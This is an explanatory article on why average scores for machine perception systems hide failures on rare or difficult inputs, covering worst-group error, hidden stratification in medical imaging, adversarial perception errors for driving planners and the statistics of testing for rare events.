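# Worst-case testing of machine perception: why average scores need tests on rare, difficult inputs

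## What does it mean to test machine perception on average and in the worst case?

Machine perception turns images and other sensor readings into a description of what they show, such as a pedestrian on the left, a tumour in one slice of a scan, or the boundary between road and pavement. Developers usually judge a perception system by its average score over many test images. Worst-case testing judges it on the hardest inputs it could reasonably encounter.

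*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical test for a self-driving car. The test set holds a million images of ordinary road, where the right response is to keep driving, and one image with a baby in front of the car, where the right response is to stop at once. A policy that ignores the camera and always drives on would get 1,000,000 of the 1,000,001 images right, or 99.9999%. A policy that stopped for the baby but braked for harmless shadows in two other images would rank lower, because it would make two mistakes instead of one.

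### What a perception model does and how developers score it

Nearly all perception models today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable internal numbers. Developers adjust these numbers using example images until the network's outputs match labels that people supplied. The output depends on the task. A classifier gives the whole image one label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A detector puts a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A segmentation model labels every pixel, which gives a car's computer the outline of the drivable road.

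Before training, developers set aside some of the labelled images, then score the finished model on them. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, write that machine-learning researchers often mean this held-out testing when they say "testing". The held-out images usually follow the same distribution as the training images, which in practice means the same cities, the same cameras and the same share of rainy days. Held-out testing is good at catching a model that has memorised its training images, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave after deployment.

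Each task has its customary number:

- Accuracy, for classification, is the share of images that get the right label.
- Intersection over union, for segmentation, is the area where the predicted and the true region overlap, divided by the total area that the two cover. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete miss gives 0.
- Mean average precision, for detection, measures how few false boxes a detector produces as one lowers its confidence threshold to find more of the real objects, averaged over all kinds of object.

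Developers normally report all of these as averages of one sort or another, over images, pixels or classes.

### The two definitions

The average-case score is the mean result over a test set, in which each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs there. The worst-case score is the result on the hardest inputs or conditions within a stated set of allowed ones. A little notation makes the difference exact. Let f be the model, x an input, y(x) the right answer for that input, and L a loss, a number for how bad the model's output is. In the simplest version L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then

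average-case loss = E[ L(f(x), y(x)) ], for x drawn from P

where P is the distribution of inputs and E is the expected value. Nobody can compute this exactly, so testers estimate it by adding up the losses on N test images and dividing by N. With the 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is one minus the result. The other quantity is

worst-case loss = max L(f(x), y(x)), over every x in S

where S is the set of allowed inputs. P has dropped out of the formula. An input in S counts in full however seldom it turns up.

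For the policy of always driving on, the average-case loss is about one in a million. The worst-case loss is 1, the maximum, provided that S includes the image of the baby. Removing that one image from S lowers the worst-case loss to 0, even though the policy hasn't changed. A claim about worst-case performance is therefore meaningless until someone specifies S. The set can also be too broad. If S contains every frame a camera could record, it includes a completely black image of a baby on an unlit road at night, and every system fails on it, as would any person.

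Shu and colleagues address this by requiring that S contain only conditions under which people would still label the object correctly. They worked with computer-rendered objects, so they could define S as a list of ranges, such as camera positions from straight below the object to straight above it and lamp brightness between two limits. This is about as explicit as an allowed set can be, but it still rests on judgement. Their experiments include no human viewers, and they remark that barrels and bowls look very similar from underneath. A person might not always be able to tell the two apart from that angle.

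A plain maximum has another awkward property. With the 0-or-1 loss, a single failure anywhere in S puts the worst-case loss at 1, and since no real system is perfect over a large set of images, nearly every system would get the same result. In practice testers soften the maximum. Shu and colleagues do it by separating the object, z, from the conditions, c, under which the camera records it, and by using a graded loss, based on the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. They look for the worst conditions for each object and then average over objects:

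mean of worst cases = E[ max L over every c in C ], for objects z drawn from Q

Here C is the set of allowed conditions and Q is the distribution of objects. The result is at most the loss on the worst combination of object and conditions. It is at least the ordinary average loss for the same objects, provided that average uses only conditions in C.

The other way is to average within each condition and compare the conditions. Yuille and Liu (2019) give an example in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. They placed a sofa in a virtual room, moved the virtual camera around it, and ran a widely used detector, Faster-RCNN, on the pictures. Its average precision for the sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. The worst-case score across viewpoints is 0.1, and the average could be anything in between,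 depending on how often each viewpoint appears in the test set.

A test can also establish more about the average than about the worst case. A random sample gives an estimate of the average, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. There is no comparable margin for the worst case unless the tester assumes something about how failures are spread through S. Finding a bad case shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a tester who finds none has learned rather little about it.

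### Rare, difficult and adversarial inputs

An input can be rare, difficult or computed by an attacker, and it can have one of these properties without the others. Discussions of worst cases tend to conflate them.

An input is rare if it seldom occurs when the system is in use. A flooded lane is rare, and so is a baby in the road, though the baby may be easy to see at noon on a clear day. Rare inputs are dangerous for a trained model because they are usually rare in the training data too. Yuille and Liu observe that data for training autonomous vehicles almost never contain babies sitting in the road, and they suspect that the detector failed on the sofa from viewpoints that were underrepresented in its training images. Rarity can therefore make an input difficult, which is probably why people confuse rarity with difficulty.

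Difficulty can also come from the scene itself. In the 2015 paper *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues call elements and relations in a scene that give vision algorithms trouble "visual hazards", and compare them to optical illusions for people. One of their examples concerns stereo vision, which works out distance by matching points between the pictures from two cameras. A surface without texture has no reliable points to match, so even something as common as a blank wall can be difficult.

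An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. The altered picture typically looks unchanged to a person, and the change is very unlikely to arise by chance. This is formally also a worst case, where S is the set of all images within a tiny distance of one given picture. Shu and colleagues contrast it with their own search, which isn't tied to one starting picture and covers every allowed viewpoint and lighting. A model that withstands the tiny changes may still fail when the camera moves overhead, so the meaning of "worst-case robustness" in the machine-learning literature depends on which set is meant.

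### Operating conditions, and errors of perception and decision

For a system intended for deployment, the natural choice of S is its operating conditions: the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which it is approved. Engineers call this the operational design domain. Zendel and colleagues start any evaluation with the same step. Before looking at any images, the evaluators write down the system's "intent", meaning its goals, and its "domain", the conditions and environment in which it should work robustly. In their own trial, the domain was indoor rooms and outdoor road scenes, including snow, fog and rain. If they had left out fog, a failure in fog would not have counted against the algorithm, but somebody would have had to make sure that nobody relied on it in fog.

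Sun and Lampert (2018) note in *KS(conf)* that a system can be expected to perform well only under the conditions it was trained for, and that none of the deep networks then in common use had a built-in way to detect when inputs had drifted outside those conditions. Training conditions are easily confused with approved conditions, which are those where the people deploying the system promise it will work. The worrying cases are the ones that fall within the approved conditions but are barely represented in the training data.

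The baby example scores what the car does, so it does not separate perception errors from decision errors. A car that drives on may have mistaken the baby for a plastic bag, which is a perception error, or it may have located the baby correctly and planned badly, which is a decision error. (A policy of always driving on uses no perception, so it cannot make a perception error.) Testing the perception model separately distinguishes the two, but does not measure the consequences of its errors. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that misclassifying a can on the street is far less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian, yet a plain accuracy figure counts both equally. They add that when several models work together, their errors can compound in ways that testing each model separately would not reveal, so a good perception result does not show that the whole car will perform well.

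### Where the proposal came from

This way of examining vision systems came from safety engineering. Zendel's group at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology borrowed the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a procedure that began in the chemical industry, in which experts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. The group gave a workshop talk, *CV HAZOP*, in 2013 and followed it with the 2015 paper, which includes a checklist of more than 900 visual hazards. The group complained that algorithms with high scores on public benchmarks often did rather badly in the real world.

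Zendel and colleagues argued that two kinds of test had been treated as one. A benchmark ranks many algorithms on a fixed dataset. Validation, in the safety engineer's sense, tests whether one algorithm reliably does its job even under difficult conditions, and a benchmark's images are unsuited to that. The word "robust" also had two meanings. In computer vision it mostly meant statistical tolerance of noisy data, while safety engineers used it to mean handling abnormal situations safely. Zendel and colleagues proposed keeping the benchmarks and adding a separate test.

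In an essay condensed from a longer 2018 paper, Yuille and Liu mainly argue that objects, viewpoints and lighting can combine in too many ways for any dataset to represent. If they are right, an average over a finite dataset "may not be meaningful", since it does not estimate the mean over the world. They propose to correct this with an idea from game theory, where a player judges a strategy by how well it does against the opponent's best reply. They expect the problem to be much smaller in medical imaging, where, for example, the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum. Shu and colleagues, who include both Yuille and Liu, use stronger wording and speak of emphasis on the worst case "instead of" reporting the average. Their own measure still averages over objects, though, so it is better read as a corrected average.

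The 2021 Google paper approaches the question through software testing. A software tester writes a unit test by taking a small piece of code, choosing an input that might break it, and stating in advance what the output should be. Even a moderate-sized software project spends hundreds of person-hours writing, running and documenting its test cases. Rostamzadeh and colleagues regard each image in a test set as a unit test, but machine-learning researchers report the pass rate and often never look at which tests failed or whether the failures form a pattern. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to supplement tests of average behaviour with tests for particular corner cases (unusual situations at the margins of normal operation). They also want failures ranked by severity, which would correct L in the notation above and could be done while still using averages.

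The comparison with software testing may hold only in part. Software has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers sort them into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test one member of each. Zendel and colleagues noted that this is difficult for vision because nobody can mathematically define the class of all images that show a tree. Some software testing methods have still carried over. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) lists several, in work going back to 2008, including metamorphic testing, in which the tester alters an input in a way that should not change the right answer and checks that the output stays the same. This partly avoids the problem of definition, because the tester can know that a car in drizzle is still a car without being able to define a car.

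## What can an average score hide, and does a better average remove it?

The average error on a test set is a sum over its subgroups, which are parts of the data that share a property such as fog or darkness. Each subgroup contributes its own error rate multiplied by its share of the images:

average error = p1 × e1 + p2 × e2 + ... + pk × ek

Here p is a subgroup's share of the images and e is the error rate within it. The equation is exact however the tester divides the images, as long as every image falls into exactly one subgroup.

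Take an invented test set of 10,000 images, 10 of which show a rare condition such as a flooded lane. Model A gets 1% of the ordinary images wrong and 60% of the rare ones. Model B gets 0.9% of the ordinary images wrong and every one of the rare ones. The expected numbers of errors are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,990 ordinary images | 99.9 | 89.9 |
| Errors on 10 rare images | 6 | 10 |
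| All errors | 105.9 | 99.9 |
| Average error | 1.059% | 0.999% |

B has the better average even though it fails on every flooded lane, because it makes ten fewer mistakes than A on ordinary road and only four more in floods. At these shares, a percentage point on ordinary images counts 999 times as much as one on rare images, so an improvement of about 0.04 points on ordinary images would cancel A's 40-point advantage on rare ones. B would be the better model if every error were equally harmful and floods made up 0.1% of real driving.

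A better average does eventually help, and the same equation shows when. No term in the sum is negative, so a subgroup's error rate can't exceed the average error divided by the subgroup's share. For B that limit is 0.999% divided by 0.1%, or about 1,000%, which is no limit at all because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The average error has to fall below 0.1%, roughly a tenth of either model's, before it limits the error rate on flooded lanes. At 0.05%, the model must get at least half of them right. For a condition that makes up one image in a million, the average error would first have to fall below one in a million.

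### Worst-group error and the tail of the losses

The simplest remedy is to report the highest error rate among the subgroups, known as the worst-group error. It is 60% for A and 100% for B. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) derive it by considering how the mix of subgroups might change after deployment, for example because a car moves to a wetter city. Under any new mix, the expected error is still a weighted average of the subgroup error rates, so the worst-group error is the highest average error that a change in the mix could produce. They prefer considering only changes in the mix to allowing for every distribution within some mathematical distance of the training data, because the wider set can lead to overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible cases.

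Unlike worst-group error, conditional value at risk does not require anybody to name the groups. This measure from finance is the mean of the worst share of losses. A bank, for example, might average its losses over the worst 5% of trading days. For a vision model and a share of 0.1%, the tester would sort the 10,000 images by loss and average the ten highest losses.

This doesn't work if the loss for each image is 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Model A makes about 106 mistakes and model B about 100, so each model's ten worst losses are all 1, and the measure is 100% for both. Those ten images may not include a flooded lane, because a mistake on an ordinary image has the same loss. Any model that errs on more than 0.1% of images also gets 100%. For a model that errs less often, the measure equals its average error divided by 0.1%. Either way, the tester could calculate the measure from the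 average alone.

One solution is to use a graded loss, such as the distance in metres between a pedestrian's real position and the model's predicted position. The ten worst losses are then the ten largest distances, and two models with the same number of mistakes can have different scores. The other solution is to average within each condition first, as with the sofa seen from different viewpoints, and then take the mean over the worst share of conditions.

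Averaging within conditions can also mislead, because the worst of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true error rate. Suppose a model gets 1% of images wrong under every one of 1,000 conditions, and the tester has ten images of each. About four conditions will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance. A tester who picks out the worst conditions should therefore score them again on fresh images before relying on the results.

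### Subgroups that nobody had labelled

All this assumes that the tester knows which subgroups to look at. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied what happens when labels are too coarse. A label like "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different and carry different risks, and a model may do well on the common kinds and badly on a rare one. They called this hidden stratification.

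Their best-known finding concerns pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. They took an existing model for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and had a radiologist review its mistakes. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a visible drain, and 80% had one.

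The group scored the model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A drain means doctors have already found and treated the problem, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

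The size of the gap is a little uncertain. If all three figures used the same X-rays without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91 rather than 0.87. The direction of the gap is much easier to trust, especially since it also appeared in later work with other models.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture model with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those a radiologist had described as subtle. It missed about twelve fractures, around seven of them in the neck of the bone, although fractures there made up just 13% of the cases. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the 90.0% figure is based on about four misses.

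A model can do poorly on a subgroup without putting patients at much risk. A third dataset contained X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to fingers. A model that sorted them into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the lower score was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

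They also tried to find the subgroups automatically by clustering similar images and comparing the clusters' error rates. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax: 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. For the arm X-rays, it hardly separated the subgroups.

Finding such groups is still hard. Hospitals record age and sex, so developers can easily score a model by those, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses differences in the image signal that clinical records don't include. Clustering can also miss groups, because it usually works on the network's internal features, and training pushes the network to ignore the nuisance variation that testers are looking for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that most methods for improving the worst group assume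 that the groups have already been identified.

### A better average with a worse worst group

Sagawa and colleagues studied the simpler case where the groups are known in advance. They built a dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, so a network could usually classify a bird correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After standard training, their network classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

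In their second image task, the network had to classify hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 41.1%. The network had classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so it had memorised its few examples of blond men without learning to classify new ones reliably.

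They then tried training that minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. On its own this did nothing for CelebA, since a network that has memorised all its training images has no losses left to reduce. It worked once they added a strong penalty on large internal weights, which prevents memorisation. The results for CelebA look rather like the invented models A and B:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
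|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard, with strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, with strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Adding the penalty to standard training raised average accuracy by one point and lowered worst-group accuracy by about three. A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the model in the second row, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy in the table, over a model whose average is 2.3 points lower but whose worst-group accuracy is 48.9 points higher.

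### The same failures in current models

The networks in those two studies are several generations old. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) repeated the chest-drain test on eight foundation models, large networks that learn from big, general collections of data before developers adapt them to a task. Six of the eight had learned from medical images. The test set held 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. A tube was visible in 74% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 11% of the others, so a program that looked only for the tube would have been right 81% of the time.

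Li and colleagues singled out the quarter of cases with the smallest pneumothorax. First they kept each model's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Two of the models then caught 96.7% and 95.6% of the small cases with a tube. On small cases without one, all eight did no better than guessing. When they let the whole network adapt, the best model, MedImageInsights, caught 72.0% of the small cases without a tube. Its overall AUC hardly moved, from 0.958 to 0.959, so the headline figure gave almost no sign of the improvement. (The share of cases caught also depends on where one sets the threshold for an alarm, which the AUC ignores, and that may account for some of the difference.)

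Another test supports the idea that the models were relying on the tube. Li and colleagues asked them to outline the pneumothorax instead of just reporting it. All of them did poorly on small cases, with or without a tube, as we would expect if they had learned to associate the tube with the diagnosis but had not learned what the air itself looks like.

Models that answer questions in words can have an even wider blind spot. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports aggregate results for several such models on 6,048 items from ChestX-ray14. Two of them, a version of Qwen2.5-VL and a medical model called HuatuoGPT, missed the pneumothorax in all 432 positive cases. On one X-ray where two other models detected the condition, these two ruled it out in fluent, anatomically specific language. The 432 cases amount to 7% of the test, so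 missing all of them can lower overall accuracy only slightly.

The drain can also cause the opposite mistake. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning and, in one case, wrongly reported a pneumothorax. When asked for evidence, it cited the drain. This is a single example that the developers chose to disclose, so we can't tell from it how often the mistake happens, but it shows that written reasoning can make a shortcut visible to a doctor, who can then dismiss the conclusion.

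Outside medicine, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about real images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where a misleading association caused the error. From these it built a test of 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of association, mostly with synthetic images. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% correctly. The score is low partly because every question started from one model's failures, but it also means that other models shared many of the same weaknesses. Extra training on similar examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on associations left out of the training. Training can evidently reduce such failures, but only if the developer knows about them.

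### Errors that score well and cause crashes

Even within the right subgroups, an error rate counts mistakes equally, whatever their consequences. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that would score well on standard metrics but still make a simulated car crash. They fed made-up errors directly to the planner, the software that decides how to drive, without using camera images.

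The search first made one vehicle at a time invisible to the planner, to see which omissions caused a collision. It then shortened the period of invisibility to the minimum that still caused a crash. Finally, it restored detections at random and added small errors in position and angle, keeping a change only if the perception score went up and the crash still happened.

The researchers had previously tuned the car's software to get through 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each scenario without a collision. The search still found crashes in all five scenarios, on city streets and highways. In a left turn across traffic, the planner received 389 correct detections, with an average position error of 6 centimetres, and only one detection was missing. This scored 0.98 on a standard detection metric with a maximum of 1. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile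 of a leading detector's scores on real driving data.

These crashes depended on very specific combinations of errors. When Sadeghi and colleagues randomly perturbed the errors, the crashes quickly disappeared while the scores stayed high. Each sequence of errors was fairly likely under their statistical model of the detector, but nobody can compute the total probability of all such sequences. The experiment shows that a high perception score doesn't guarantee safe driving, but not how often high-scoring perception leads to crashes on real roads.

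Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, measured the errors that an open-source driving system makes on recorded drives, first with only the front camera and then with only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Then, without searching for bad cases, they reproduced those errors in 500 simulated runs per sensor in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. Both versions detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera version came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, which they count as equivalent to a collision. The lidar version never came that close. The camera version had put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner didn't predict a collision.

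Piazzoni and colleagues list four things that common metrics leave out:

- Timing matters, because one long gap in detection is worse than the same number of scattered misses.
- A box that is too close to the car and one that is too far away can overlap equally well with the real object and have very different effects.
- Most objects in a scene have no bearing on what the car should do next.
- Some planners cope well with a kind of error that defeats others.

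The last point limits any perception score, including the safety-weighted metrics that some researchers have proposed. Adding an obstacle can even make near-collisions less common. Piazzoni and colleagues added a slow car ahead of the test vehicle, which might also have hidden the pedestrian. The camera version's near-collision rate fell from 99.2% to 59.0% because the slow car made it drive more slowly.

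### Does accuracy on hard images follow ordinary accuracy?

If models that do better on ordinary images also do better on unfamiliar ones, developers can improve results on hard cases by raising the average score. This is a serious argument for worrying less about what the average hides. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern by comparing many models on ordinary test data and on data from a different distribution, including satellite images, wildlife pictures and altered versions of standard photograph collections. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue samples.

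Lohn (2020) gives related grounds for optimism in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. He argues that performance falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data, rather than suddenly, as the common criticism that these systems are brittle suggests.

Neither argument settles whether performance is good enough in absolute terms. Lohn himself considers the failure rates far too high even on familiar data. A classifier that handles ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet the least demanding aviation level he lists, one failure per thousand hours. This calculation is harsh because it treats every misclassified image as a system failure, while a well-designed system can tolerate many such errors. Accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on a subgroup, just as ordinary accuracy can.

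Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, make it possible to separate a higher score on hard images from a smaller gap. They trained segmentation models on clean images and tested them on almost 400,000 artificially corrupted ones, with 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other damage. In most cases, models that did better on clean images also did better on damaged ones. Some of their results on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, are below, as mean intersection over union in percent:

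| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow | JPEG compression | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 47.4 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 6.4 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 40.2 | 14.9 |
| Xception-71 with Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 64.0 | 14.4 | 32.0 | 7.3 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 5.5 |

The first two rows fit the optimistic view, since Xception-71 beats the much smaller MobileNet-V2 in every column. It also loses less in fog, falling 14.5 points from its clean score while MobileNet-V2 falls 24.6. But in snow it falls 59.8 points, slightly more than MobileNet-V2's 58.3, so the better model did not narrow the gap between clear weather and snow. Its score in snow is 18.8, which would be useless for driving.

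The other two rows are exceptions. The Dense Prediction Cell is a component that an automated search selected for its performance on clean images. Adding it raised the clean score by 0.2 points but cut the score under Gaussian noise by about half, and Kamann and Rother suspect that the search fitted the design too closely to clean data. GSCNN had the best scores in the comparison on clean images and in fog, but under JPEG compression it scored less than a third as high as Xception-71. A model's average performance can therefore be a good predictor of how it handles one kind of difficulty and a poor predictor for another.

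Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse. When data are noisy and include features irrelevant to the task, models with higher ordinary accuracy can tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. For a simple linear classifier, they proved when the out-of-distribution error must be large. The pattern Miller and colleagues found therefore depends on the data, though the paper doesn't show how often real projects meet the conditions for a reversal.

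*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It compared 194 public models that match images to captions, setting each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, against its worst-group accuracy on two other tasks. The first task was classifying hair colour on CelebA. The second, UrbanCars, was classifying cars as urban or country types in composite pictures where the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer.

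On the hair-colour task, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.68, where 1 means both measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For UrbanCars it was only 0.27. Two models with nearly identical ImageNet accuracies, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst UrbanCars groups. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the second model was being misled.

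Making a model bigger didn't reliably help either. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the model changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the effect of size seems unpredictable rather than harmful. Larger models tended to improve most on pictures where the background and the second object matched the car. The amount of training data was a more reliable predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.41.

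ImageNet and UrbanCars are different tasks, so the weak correlation doesn't directly compare average and worst-group accuracy on the same images. Some models may simply be poor at using the researchers' captions to tell car types apart. Using another set of captions raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19. The study left out proprietary systems, and its largest model had 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so it doesn't show how the largest commercial models behave.

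Some models did well on both tasks. The one with 86.4% on UrbanCars also reached 89.2% in its worst CelebA group, the highest CelebA figure among the models that Sarridis and colleagues single out as the best overall trade-offs. But only six of the 194 models were in the top 20 on both tasks, so a developer who has checked a model against one misleading cue still has to check it against others.

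## How much random testing would it take to meet the rare cases?

If a test set of 50,000 images contains no flooded lane, collecting more images sometimes solves the problem. The number needed depends on how rare flooded lanes are and on what the tester wants to learn about them.

### The chance of meeting a rare condition

Suppose a condition occurs in a share p of all images, and a tester draws n images at random, each independently of the others. One image misses the condition with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

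chance of at least one example = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a condition appears in one in a million images, a random test set of 50,000 images has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one example. About nineteen in twenty such test sets contain none, and on those, a model's score would not drop even if it always failed on the condition.

| Random images | Chance of at least one example | Expected number of examples |
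|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 693,000 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | practically 100% | 100 |

Three million random images will probably include the condition, but a handful of examples is too few to measure a model's error rate well. A model that gets half of such images wrong still has a one-in-eight chance of getting three out of three right. Estimating the error rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 examples, which would require about 100 million random images.

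Video makes these numbers look easier to reach than they are. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 50,000 frames in 83 minutes, but neighbouring frames show the same street. If the condition appears in one frame in a million but lasts for 100 frames each time, it begins on average only once in 100 million frames. The chance that a continuous recording of 50,000 frames includes any of it is about 0.05%, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Testers should therefore count separate encounters rather than frames.

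### What a test without failures proves

A similar calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. If a system's true failure rate is F, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − F)^n. To find the highest F that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

F ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is small. The result, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

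If a model makes no mistakes on 50,000 images, the limit is 60 failures per million. Failing on every example of a one-in-a-million condition adds one failure per million images, so the model could fail every time under sixty such conditions and still be within the limit.

Safety standards often require far lower failure rates. The strictest aviation level that Lohn lists is one failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying round the clock. Lohn also quotes two standards that caution against assigning software a failure rate at all. The American military standard states that the probability of a software function failing "cannot be based on historical data".

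Redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed. The automotive standard lets engineers meet its highest level with two independent components that each meet a lower level. By Lohn's approximate rates, each component would then need 30 million hours without a failure, instead of the 300 million a single component would need. But the components have to fail independently, and fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

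### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report treated each mile as a trial and asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

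They also asked two harder questions, since no real fleet will be free of failures. Their results, in miles, are:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
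| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are much larger because the precision of a count improves only with its square root. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would need about 12.5 years to drive the miles given for deaths in the first row, 400 years for the second and 500 for the third.

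These mileages depend heavily on the assumptions. Accepting 50% confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. One death during the test would raise the 275 million to about 435 million, and two deaths would raise it to about 580 million. The 11 billion miles apply to a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a better than 80% chance of completing 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that its death rate is below the human one.

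### The mileage so far, and the trouble with updates

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had reported just over 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter, the same pace given in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

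This doesn't settle the question about deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody died, and Waymo's safety page counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its total can't be used directly in the formula. For injuries, the mileage is ample by RAND's standards, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The miles also come from an operating taxi service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving could prove before release, and their pessimism about that still looks justified.

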